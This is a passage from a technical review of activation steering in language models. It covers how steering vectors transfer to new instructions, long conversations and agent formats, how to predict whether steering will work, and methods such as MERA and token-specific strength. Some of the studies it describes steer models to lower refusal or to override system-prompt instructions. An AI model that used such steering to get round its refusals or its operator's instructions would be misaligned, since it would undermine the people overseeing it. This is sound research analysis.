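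On AxBench, which scores the target concept, instruction-following and fluency together, MetaSteer beat prompting in all six models tested. The margin was large in Llama 3.2 3B (1.62 against 0.97) and small in Qwen3 4B (1.59 against 1.53). Because the comparison is with prompting, it does not show how much context-dependent steering improves on a fixed vector. MetaSteer also differs from ordinary steering in where it intervenes and how it is trained, and either difference could explain its success.

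MetaSteer's shift in activations, averaged over each concept's prompts, was closely aligned with the difference-of-means vector for some concepts and less so for others. But averaging removes the variation between prompts, so close alignment for a concept does not mean that a fixed vector would suit each of its prompts.

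## Using a vector under new instructions and in agents

Most of the tests described so far apply a vector to new questions with the same format and instructions as the questions used to build it. An operator is more likely to build a vector once and use it under many different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), user instructions and conversation histories. The model may also run as an agent, working through several steps and calling outside tools such as a search engine. A vector that works on new questions of the same kind can still fail when the context changes.

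### Changed instructions

Tan and colleagues changed the context of their two-option questions by adding one sentence. For questions about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, the sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or its opposite. They put it either in front of the user's question or in the system prompt, where it replaced the usual request to be helpful, honest and concise. They tested four changes:

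| Instruction when building the vector | Instruction when steering |
|---|---|
| None | User message encourages the behaviour |
| None | User message discourages the behaviour |
| System prompt encourages the behaviour | User message discourages it |
| System prompt discourages the behaviour | User message encourages it |

Tan and colleagues describe the last two as conflicts between the system prompt and the user. But none of their listed prompts contains both opposing instructions, so the model never has to choose between them. The vector comes from prompts with one instruction and has to work on prompts with the other.

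Across datasets, average steerability before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, so behaviours that were easier to steer than others mostly remained so. But rank correlation doesn't measure a loss shared by all datasets, and would still be 1 if steerability halved on every one. Steerability did fall on average, especially in Qwen, and on some datasets it ended up far above or below its original value. The amount of variation within a dataset was less consistent, with correlations of 0.54 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen. These figures don't show whether steering had the opposite of its intended effect on the same prompts before and after the change.

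To measure transfer, Tan and colleagues define relative steerability:

relative steerability = slope of the old vector in the new context / slope of a vector built in the new context

Relative steerability compares the old vector with one made for the new context. The vectors for each behaviour were first rescaled to the same length, so that a vector would not seem better just because it was longer. A value of 1 means that the old vector works as well as the new one, but steering may still have become weaker. For example, if the slope was 2 before the change and both vectors have a slope of 0.5 after it, relative steerability is 1 even though three quarters of the effect has gone.

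Steering vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the two instructions. Tan and colleagues measured the gap between the model's average logit differences under the two instructions. The rank correlation between this gap and relative steerability was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. They excluded cases with a baseline slope below 0.25, where the relative steerability ratio would mostly reflect noise.

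This pattern is awkward because people usually steer towards behaviour that a model does not normally show. Suppose an operator builds an honesty vector under an ordinary system prompt, where the model is mostly honest, to protect against prompts that make it lie. Those prompts change the model's behaviour most, so the vector would tend to transfer worst to the prompts it was meant to protect against. But the correlations are weak, and the gap accounts for only about 7% and 21% of the variation in ranks. A large gap is a good reason to test the vector again, but it does not mean the vector will fail.

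The gap was a better predictor of the vector's direction. The larger the gap, the less similar the vectors from the two contexts were, with correlations of −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. Instructions therefore change the direction that a difference of means finds, but the old direction often still works. Similarly, Braun and colleagues' seven methods produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, but the vectors steered about equally well on average.

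### Instructions that oppose the vector

*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to use one programming language or library while steering them towards its rival. The vector could often compete with the instruction or override it. It worked best for common choices such as Python and NumPy, and less consistently for rarer ones such as CuPy and Seaborn. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the strongest overrides, but its results also differed most between the two directions within a pair. Rare libraries may start from a lower probability and so need stronger steering.

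Herbster and colleagues also steered successfully against an opposing system prompt. This conflicts less with Tan and colleagues' pattern than it seems to, because half of Herbster and colleagues' training examples came from a model given that kind of prompt. The vector therefore did not have to transfer from a context in which the model was behaving well.

The honesty vector also worked in contexts further from its training. On MASK, a benchmark of prompts that pressure the model to lie, it raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. After fine-tuning on risky financial data lowered the model's score to 46.2%, steering with the original model's vector raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method.

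Steering was less successful at changing which instruction the model obeys. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) built a vector to make the model favour the system prompt over the user. The system prompt demanded fewer than five words, the user demanded more than thirty, and the question was "What is the capital of China?" Steering affected how the model followed instructions, but did not consistently make it favour the system prompt, and the effects somewhat resembled those of random disturbances. One question is weak evidence, but changing the priority between two instructions may be harder than pushing the model towards a particular kind of answer.

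### Long conversations

The context also changes as a conversation grows, even if the instructions stay the same. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in 20-turn conversations. With a difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept fell from 36% to 10%. With a system prompt instead of steering, it fell from 91% to 71%.

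The paper's own method held up better, falling from 93% to 80%. It also adds a fixed direction at one layer, but first removes variation that the target concept shares with other concepts. A fixed direction can therefore keep working through a long conversation. The difference of means already scored poorly at the start, so the length of the conversation only partly explains its low final score.

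Training on longer contexts can also reduce the drift. *DIAL* (2026) learns its steering from example replies and applies it at every token. When trained only on single replies, it scored 0.65 lower overall on turns 2 to 10 than on the same requests asked alone. By turn 10 its score was 0.75, compared with 0.16 without steering. When half the training examples included earlier conversation turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. This suggests that much of the drift came from the difference between the training and test contexts.

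Drift also depends on the behaviour being steered and the length of the conversation. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, even uniform steering kept honesty and coherence high over five-turn honesty conversations, but the model's responses lost coherence over ten turns of emotional support.

### From chat to agents

The most detailed comparison of chat and agents comes from Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*. Each request appeared once as an ordinary chat message and once inside a ReAct prompt, a common agent format in which the model alternates between written thoughts, tool calls and the tools' replies. The tool always returned the same value, so it added no variation of its own. The vectors came from chat, and the main ones changed how often the model refused. Pinto summarised the comparison with a transfer ratio:

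T = effect of steering in the agent / effect of steering in chat

Measured by T, putting a model into an agent can double a vector's effect or more than halve it. For a vector that lowers refusal, tested on about 200 requests per model, T was 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B, 1.41 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B. In three other models, T was not clearly different from 1.

In the three models where Pinto measured it, the added direction reached the late layers in the agent format at 83% to 116% of its strength in chat, so the change in its effect must come from how the model responds to it. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the change appeared when Pinto added the instructions for the ReAct format, before the model had read any tool reply. The list of tools and the tool replies made no clear difference. An operator may therefore need to test a vector again after changing only the format of a prompt, even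 if the model uses no tools.

The ratio also depended on the behaviour. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 1.45 for lowering refusal in a larger test and 0.78 for sycophancy, though the sycophancy interval (0.55 to 1.06) includes 1.

### Why one strength is not enough

Each of these ratios comes from one steering strength or a narrow range of strengths. Pinto's follow-up, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, instead fits a dose-response curve in each context. An invented example shows why this matters. In chat, steering has a maximum effect of 80 percentage points and a half-effect strength of 4. The agent's curve could differ from this in three ways:

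- It could shift to the right, with the same maximum but a half-effect strength of 6.
- It could be lower, with a maximum of 26 and the same half-effect strength.
- It could change in both respects, with a maximum of 60 and a half-effect strength of 3.

With a Hill curve of steepness n = 4, the effects in percentage points are:

| Strength α | Chat | Agent, shifted | Agent, lower | Agent, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
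| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 13 | 13 | 46 |
| 8 | 75 | 61 | 24 | 59 |
| 16 | 80 | 78 | 26 | 60 |

The shifted curve and the lower curve both give a ratio of 0.33 at α = 4, but the operator can recover the 40-point effect only on the shifted curve, by raising the strength to 6. No strength will produce an effect above 26 points on the lower curve. If both properties change, steering appears twice as effective in the agent at α = 2 and about a fifth less effective at α = 8.

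The same problem occurs in the real data. In the first study, a vector that raises refusal had a ratio of only 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 4, which made it look as if the vector barely worked in the agent. The follow-up found that the half-effect strength was only about a fifth higher in the agent than in chat (5.9 versus 4.8). The effect probably rises so steeply with strength that at 4 it had begun to appear in chat but not yet in the agent.

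In Qwen2.5-7B, the half-effect strength moved the other way, from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the agent. A strength chosen in chat would therefore be too weak for the Llama agent and stronger than necessary for the Qwen agent. The table gives the five main comparisons (strengths are not comparable between models):

| Model | Aim of the vector | Change in half-effect strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
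| Llama-3.1-8B | Raise refusal | +1.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Raise refusal | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lower refusal | −10.9 | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Lower refusal | −5.5 | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Raise refusal | −0.2 | −1.3 to 0.8 |

Pinto also checked whether opposite shifts could produce the same ratio, by pairing a strength from a comparison where the half-effect strength rose with one from a comparison where it fell. The two ratios had overlapping intervals in nine of the 80 pairs.

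Shifting the curve sideways fitted all five comparisons better than changing its height. Pinto then removed the strongest settings, where the vector separated chat from agent no better than random vectors did, and the shift remained clearly better in only three comparisons. Another test ruled out a pure shift, which is consistent with the ratios crossing 1 as the strength rises. Under a pure shift, the two curves have the same shape and maximum, and the one further to the right is lower at every strength, so the ratio never crosses 1.

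### How far to trust the agent results

The argument against relying on one ratio holds regardless of data quality because it follows from the shape of the curves. The measured shifts are less certain. Both studies have a single independent author, Pinto, and use a purpose-built test with a dummy tool instead of an established agent benchmark. In the follow-up, an autonomous AI system designed and ran the experiments and scored the results, while Pinto set the direction and reviewed the work. Pinto publishes an unusually full list of the errors that audits found.

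The follow-up made eight comparisons on six models, and Pinto excluded two of the comparisons from the main conclusions. One was the OLMo-2-7B comparison mentioned earlier, in which the text broke down at the strongest setting. In the remaining six, dropping incoherent answers sometimes left very few of the 200 requests with usable answers in both contexts, and in one case only eight. The requests that were left may not be typical of the rest.

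The claim that models shift in opposite directions depends on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model with a clear rise. Without the strongest settings, Llama's estimate is still positive, but its interval includes zero.

Apart from the agent format, the two contexts also differ in their instructions. The chat prompt encourages the model to comply, and the agent prompt does not. This could change how likely the model is to refuse before any steering, and that change alone can move the half-effect strength. In the first study, Pinto tested whether differences in this starting point could explain the results in Qwen2.5-7B. For raising refusal, the effect predicted from the starting point differed from the observed effect by 67 percentage points, so the starting point is probably not the whole cause.

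The studies also do not rule out an explanation that Kang and colleagues (2026) proposed for drift in conversations. A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and keeps attending to them, so the effects of past steering can build up. Pinto recomputed the whole transcript at every turn and at first argued that this ruled out the problem. Pinto withdrew the argument in the follow-up, because steering every token again during the recomputation produces the same stored results.

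Finally, Pinto tried to forecast the shift using measurements that require no generated text. On four cases, the forecast explained 99.9% of the variation with one way of scaling the measurements, but it did worse than guessing the average with every other scaling that Pinto considered defensible. Pinto then registered a two-part prediction for Gemma-3-12B before running the experiment, and both parts failed. At present, an operator who wants to know how a vector will behave in an agent has to measure it there, at several strengths.

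### Choosing an action

An agent often has more than two possible actions, so steering it away from one wrong action may lead it to another. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered such choices in seven models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. Their main benchmark has four actions: call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. They made a separate vector for each common mistake and used a classifier to decide when to apply it.

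On 87 test requests, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. Steering changed its choice on 52 of them, to the right action in 38 cases and to another wrong action in 14. A score based only on whether the model stopped calling the tool would have counted all 52 as successes.

Steering can also turn correct decisions into wrong ones, and a good average can hide these failures, as it does with anti-steerable prompts. In Phi-3.5-mini, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, compared with 14 for random vectors. But the classifier also triggered steering on 93 requests that the model had already handled correctly, and steering made 52 of those decisions wrong.

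Li and Li tested single decisions before any tool ran, so their results do not show how errors build up over a longer task. Herbster and colleagues tested a longer interaction, the game Among Us, in which two impostors lie to the other players. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Steering could also have raised the win rate by making the impostors worse at the game, and the target method had substantially lowered the same model's MMLU score. The mirror method lowered that score much less, so its smaller gain is better evidence that honesty caused the impostors to lose more often.

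## Predicting the outcome and adapting the intervention

When steering works on only some prompts, an operator needs either a warning of failure or a method that adjusts to each prompt. A warning can come at three stages, and a later one takes more computation but gives the predictor more information.

| Stage | What the prediction needs | What it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| Before any steering | Activations from the training examples, or the text of the new prompt | Choosing behaviours and layers |
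| After a few steered tokens | A short steered opening and one unsteered pass over it | Abandoning a bad attempt early, or choosing which strength to try next |
| After the full answer | The whole answer and another pass over it | Checking an answer without a judge model |

### Before any steering

Predictions at this stage mostly rate whole datasets, as directional agreement and d′ do. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such measures on 38 multiple-choice datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

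SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation, so the ratio includes spread in every direction, whereas d′ includes only spread along the steering vector. For the three invented questions that gave the vector (2, 0) at the start, the squared length is 4 and the total variance is 2, so the ratio is 2.

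Across datasets, layers and models, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. Part of this correlation may result from how the two measures are defined, because a longer vector raises the ratio and can also steepen the slope.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means recovered that direction. This suggests that a high ratio means the vector points in the right direction. But the artificial data always contain a single true direction, so the test doesn't cover behaviours that lack one.

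A more practical use of such measures is to choose the layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More*, from November 2026, ranked 22 layers by d′ for five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full search with five strengths per layer takes 110 steered runs. Steering only at the top-ranked layer takes five, and choosing among the top three takes 15. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut recovered:

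| Test and source of the vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, end of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some of the layer choices were poor, which the medians don't show. On Llama's two-option hallucination questions, steering at the best layer raised the share of target answers from 36% to 80%, but steering at the top-ranked layer raised it only to 48%. On Llama's sycophancy questions, steering at the layers ranked highest by d′ did slightly worse than no steering. Each test set had only 50 questions or 32 open-ended prompts, so small differences are weak evidence.

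There are fewer ways to predict the outcome for a single prompt before steering. Gadgil and colleagues' network uses the prompt's text to choose which layer to steer, and Billa's failure types can be assigned only after steering has failed.

### After a few steered tokens

SteerBoost, the predictor that Fan and colleagues trained on their ASTEER data, makes its prediction after the model has begun its answer. The model generates a few tokens with the steering vector switched on, then processes the prompt and those same tokens again with the vector switched off. Because the text is identical in both passes, any difference in the activations comes directly from the vector.

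SteerBoost compares the two passes at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens and at seven layers, from the steering layer to 15 layers above it. At each of these 28 positions it computes four quantities from the steered activation h̃, the unsteered activation h and the steering vector v. The example column uses v = (2, 0), h = (1, 3) and h̃ = (2, 4).

| What it measures | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
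| How closely the steered activation points along the vector | cos(h̃, v) | 0.45 |
| How far steering moved the activation | ‖h̃ − h‖ | 1.41 |
| How much of its original direction the activation kept | cos(h̃, h) | 0.99 |
| How much of the movement followed the vector | cos(h̃ − h, v) | 0.71 |

At the steering layer, the movement is αv by construction, so the last quantity is 1 on every prompt. It is informative only in later layers, where the model's computation can change the direction of the movement.

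Other features measure how these quantities change between the first token and later ones. One, for example, is the distance moved at token t divided by the distance moved at the first token. SteerBoost feeds all these features, along with the vector's length and the steering strength, into gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.

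Fan and colleagues report the results as macro-F1. For each of the three outcomes, precision is the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. A perfect classifier scores 1. If half of all attempts were under-steered, a classifier that always predicted under-steering would score 0.22.

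The tests covered 120 concepts from SteerBoost's training data, in new combinations with prompts, and 30 concepts that were not in that data. The table gives macro-F1 for difference-of-means vectors. Its last two columns show results for a version whose only inputs were the vector's length and the steering strength.

| Model | All features, familiar | All features, new | Length and strength, familiar | Length and strength, new |
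|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The restricted version uses no information about the prompt, yet in Llama its score came within 0.02 of the full version's on familiar concepts. Every concept has its own vector, so the trees can probably identify a familiar concept by its vector's length and predict from the strengths that suited it before. Much of the score on familiar concepts may therefore not come from distinguishing between prompts. This method doesn't work on new concepts, where the activations add 0.08 to 0.17, though some of that gain could also come from differences between concepts. Scoring SteerBoost on one concept at one strength, with only the prompt varying, would show how well it predicts steering's effect on individual prompts, which Tan and colleagues found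 to vary widely.

The scores were lower for vectors taken from a linear classifier, ranging from 0.68 to 0.74 on familiar concepts and from 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones.

The first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the trees' total feature importance in all three models. Direction mattered more than distance, and the two cosines involving v contributed most. A simpler linear classifier that uses one steered activation did about as well on familiar concepts if one already knew the best token and layer, but its score fell by 0.09 to 0.13 on new concepts.

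### Trusting a single prediction

SteerBoost was best at recognising over-steering, identifying 87% to 93% of cases, compared with 68% to 77% of under-steered attempts. Success was the hardest outcome to recognise. SteerBoost misclassified 20% to 37% of successful attempts as under-steered, so its recall on successes was at most 63% to 80%, depending on the model and type of vector.

Somebody deciding whether to rely on one steered answer needs the precision of a predicted success, which Fan and colleagues do not report. It depends on how common success is, and in their data only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded. Here is an invented set of 1,000 attempts with recalls close to the reported ones:

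| True outcome | Predicted under-steered | Predicted success | Predicted over-steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-steered (400) | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Success (200) | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| Over-steered (400) | 0 | 40 | 360 |

The macro-F1 is 0.77, between SteerBoost's results on new and familiar concepts. But only 140 of the 280 predicted successes are real, so a forecast of success would be right half the time. This is still much better than the 20% chance of success without a forecast.

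At a well-chosen strength, more attempts succeed, so precision should improve. With 500 successes, 400 under-steered attempts and 100 over-steered ones, 76% of predicted successes would be correct if the recall for each class stayed the same. But recall might drop, because the reported figures include many attempts at strengths so weak or so strong that the outcome was obvious.

These errors matter less in a search for the right strength, because a judge checks each full answer and the predictor only has to put promising strengths near the front. SteerBoost's search, which stops at the first success or after 20 tries, reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search over all 45 strengths, with about 11% of the decoded tokens. (The 98% is relative to what the exhaustive search achieved, so it does not mean that 98% of prompts succeeded.)

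A fairer comparison is with a search that starts at the weakest strength and also stops at the first success. SteerBoost used about 40% of that search's tokens. Its overhead is a modest 270 tokens, six at each of 45 strengths.

Early prediction may be harder in larger models. SteerBoost's three models have at most 3 billion parameters. In larger models, a forecast from the first six tokens could miss mid-answer corrections like those *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found in Llama-3.3-70B. An earlier version of that paper, *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), identified 26 sparse-autoencoder features linked to these corrections, and switching them off reduced the number of restarts by 25%. A predictor for large models might also need to use such features.

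### After the full answer

Once the answer exists, one can ask where it lies along the steering direction. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tested whether this position reveals success. After generating a steered answer, its researchers ran the model over the text again without steering, took the activation a and computed

κ = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the mean positive and mean negative training activations. A κ of 1 matches the average positive example and −1 the average negative one. In the small example from the start, the two means are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so an answer with the activation (2.5, 5) has a κ of 0.5. The rule under test was that a positive κ means success.

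The researchers scored the rule with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. On two-option questions, the coefficient was 0.92 or higher in all three models for short-sightedness, corrigibility and hallucination, but between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy. Peak d′ values were 5 to 10 for the first three behaviours and at most 2.5 for the other two, so an operator can tell from the training data whether the rule is worth using.

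But the rule mostly detects which letter the model picked and whether that letter fits the behaviour. That can save labelling effort, though it doesn't explain why steering worked on one question and not another.

The rule failed on open-ended answers. In eight of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour tested with vectors averaged over whole responses, every steered answer showed the behaviour, so always predicting success would have been right every time. In the other seven, the coefficient ranged from −0.11 to 0.20. With about 30 answers per test, values up to about 0.36 can arise by chance.

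Weak separation in the training data only partly explains the poor predictions. Vectors taken from the end of the prompt had d′ values as high as 29, but their predictions were also mostly near chance. Those vectors represent the model's state before it starts writing, but the test applied them to finished text.

The cut-off at zero may also explain the poor results. Several coefficients were exactly 0, as happens when all the answers fall on the same side of the cut-off. The positions might still rank the answers correctly, and a measure that doesn't use the cut-off would show whether they do.

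### Abstaining when steering is unlikely to help

A prediction can also determine whether and how strongly to steer. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou et al., 2025) introduced MERA, a method that steers models away from wrong answers and does nothing where it predicts no benefit. MERA trains a linear probe, w · h, to predict the model's error from an activation h, where the error is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. It then finds the smallest change to the activation that brings the predicted error down to a threshold θ.

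The shortest route runs along w, because moving sideways adds length without changing w · h. Setting w · (h + λw) equal to θ and solving for λ gives the change

λw, where λ = (θ − w · h) / ‖w‖²

whenever the predicted error is above θ, and no change otherwise. Take w = (0.3, 0.4), h = (1, 1) and θ = 0.5. The predicted error is 0.7 and ‖w‖² is 0.25, so λ is −0.8 and the activation moves to (0.76, 0.68), where the predicted error is exactly 0.5. An activation with a higher predicted error would get a larger push.

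MERA also abstains from whole tasks. It tries ten thresholds on a calibration set of up to 250 labelled questions, and accepts one only if it improves accuracy by more than

√(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

where K is the number of thresholds, N the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of a false alarm. With K = 10, N = 250 and δ = 0.01, the required gain is 12 percentage points. If no threshold achieves it, MERA leaves the model alone. Hedström and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of improvement or no intervention. It concerns average accuracy on similar questions. If steering corrects 50 answers out of 250 and spoils 10, it passes the test, and the 10 prompts are still worse off.

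The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The proof covers scores between 0 and 1, but the change on a single question can be −1, 0 or 1, and allowing for that doubles the required gain. The experiments don't seem to follow the formula either. On one task, MERA steered Gemma-2-2B-it for a gain of less than 2 points, although the model was already 90% accurate on the test questions. The rule requires a gain of 12 points, so MERA should have abstained.

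The experiments covered five classification tasks and six small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with two ways of reading each answer. MERA left accuracy unchanged in 34 of the 60 comparisons, improved it in 24 and slightly lowered it in 2. It was safer than ordinary steering, which sometimes lowered accuracy substantially.

In many of MERA's successes, the model started well below chance. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct classified only 11% of text messages correctly as spam or not, and MERA raised this to 88%. But about 86% of the messages belong to one class, so a model that always gave the more common answer would do nearly as well. Similarly, "No" is the correct answer to 67.5% of the yes/no questions about financial news, and all six models finished between 66% and 70% when the answer was read at the end of the prompt. MERA may have mainly pushed these models towards the more common answer. On financial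 sentiment, however, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 7% to 72%, well above the 55% it would get by always giving the most common answer. On the four-option MMLU questions, where no such shortcut exists, MERA improved results in 3 of 24 comparisons.

Other researchers' tests of MERA gave mixed results. In the toxicity-reduction tests in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), MERA improved on the method it builds on, but in most settings it lowered MMLU accuracy more than the paper's own method of scaling steering strength did for the same reduction in toxicity.

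MERA relies on the direction that predicts errors also being able to correct them, which is not always the case. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a linear probe detected one type of failure with a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, but none of 29 fixed steering settings corrected it. The probe was somewhat useful for deciding which answers not to trust, since it would rank a failed answer and a sound one correctly about 61% of the time.

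Abstention works better when the operator can tell which prompts need steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) strengthened a refusal feature either on every prompt or only on prompts that a classifier had marked as unsafe:

| | No steering | Always | Only if marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of unsafe prompts | 58% | 96% | 86% |
| Refusals of safe prompts | 6% | 68% | 9% |
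| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 36% | 66% |

Selective steering kept most of the benefit and avoided nearly all the damage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar but smaller advantage when steering three models to admit that they did not know an answer. Using a probe to decide when to steer raised admissions by 29, 25 and 17 percentage points on questions that the model got wrong and was unsure about. Steering on every question raised them by 25, 12 and 15 points with the same amount of damage.

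In both cases the classifier identifies prompts where the behaviour is wanted, but not those where the vector would have the opposite effect. If an unsafe prompt is also anti-steerable, the vector would still push the model away from the wanted behaviour.

### Learning the strength of each token from prompting

An instruction in the prompt often works better than a vector, so *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) examines how the instruction changes the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte took an answer that the model had written under an instruction such as "be sycophantic", ran the model over it with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token, but the difference they measured was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It was largest at sentence boundaries and at points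 where the answer could still turn towards either agreement or disagreement.

Their method keeps a fixed direction v but lets each token set its own strength:

h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations resemble those that the instruction produces, or until the steered model assigns a high probability to the answer it wrote when given the instruction. A token gets no push if w · h + b is negative. The push is strongest where an instruction would have had the most influence, whereas MERA pushes hardest where the activation is furthest from its target.

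The table shows each method's average trait score, out of 100, for three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). Strong steering can raise trait scores while damaging the text, so the table compares the methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
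| Trained vector, same strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, same strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, varying the steering strength by token clearly helps, though much of the improvement over a difference-of-means vector comes from training the vector. Steering all layers helps far more, and token-specific strength then adds little. This is likely because, as Heyman and Vandeputte found, later layers redistribute the effect of even a uniform push so that it resembles the uneven pattern of prompting.

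On instructions about format, such as writing in capitals or in a set number of sections, the strength of each token matters much more. The figures are the percentage of instructions followed:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strength, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
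| Same strength, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting plus token-specific strength, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

With one layer and a uniform strength, three of the four models did hardly better than with no steering. This may also partly explain Fan and colleagues' low success rates on surface form, since they also used this setting. A format often depends on a few tokens, such as the one that starts a new section, and steering the rest is wasted or harmful.

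Steering still cannot produce some formats. For example, a single direction cannot specify two sections rather than three. For several kinds of instruction, training barely moved the activations closer to those produced by prompting. Combining steering with the written instruction worked best, but it lowered coherence by up to 6 points out of 100.

On the 500 concepts of AxBench, the all-layer version scored higher than prompting in both Gemma-2-2B (0.87 against 0.73, out of 2) and Gemma-2-9B (1.12 against 1.08). In Gemma-2-2B, the answers expressed the concept more strongly but became noticeably less relevant to the question.

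Heyman and Vandeputte and Hedström and colleagues report averages, so neither study shows whether the prompts that used to move the wrong way now move the right way. Gadgil and colleagues counted reversals when they adapted the layer to the prompt, and 15% to 22% of two-option prompts still failed to move in the intended direction. Token-specific strength might do better or worse on those prompts. It can scale the steering but can't reverse it, because λ is never negative. At best, it can leave a prompt that needs the opposite direction unsteered.

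## Statistical methods for finding where steering is unreliable

An operator who applies one steering vector at one strength needs to know which kinds of prompt it helps and which it harms. Doctors and economists ask the same question about drugs and social programmes, and statisticians have developed methods to answer it. Nobody appears to have published an application of these methods to steering, so the study design below is untested. The closest work, *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), uses steering to write texts that serve as treatments in other experiments.

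The choice of method depends mainly on whether the data include both outcomes for each prompt:

| Data | Estimating the effect | Checking the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Steered and unsteered outcomes for every prompt | Regress the per-prompt effect on prompt features | Held-out data, calibration, sorted groups |
| One outcome per prompt | Meta-learners or causal forests | The same checks, with weights for how likely each prompt was to receive steering |

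### Groups chosen in advance

The oldest method is an interaction term in a regression:

Y = a + bT + cG + dTG

Here T is 1 for a steered run and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 for prompts with some feature, such as "Yes" as the target answer. The effect of steering is b on prompts without the feature and b + d on prompts with it. In the earlier example, where the effect was +2 on "Yes" prompts and −0.4 on "No" prompts, b is −0.4 and d is 2.4.

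Researchers running a clinical trial must name the subgroups they will analyze before the trial starts, because they might otherwise search through many subgroups and report only those with extreme effects (Wager and Athey, 2015, *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*). If somebody tests 20 irrelevant and independent features at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is 64%. Clustering has a similar problem, since a clustering algorithm returns groups even when the population has none, and testing those groups on the same data exaggerates the evidence for them (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*).

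But a list of groups written in advance can miss unexpected ones. For steering, an obvious list would include the answer letter and whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", but these left most of the variation unexplained in some of Tan and colleagues' datasets. The newer methods search for groups in one part of the data and test them in another.

### Both outcomes on every prompt

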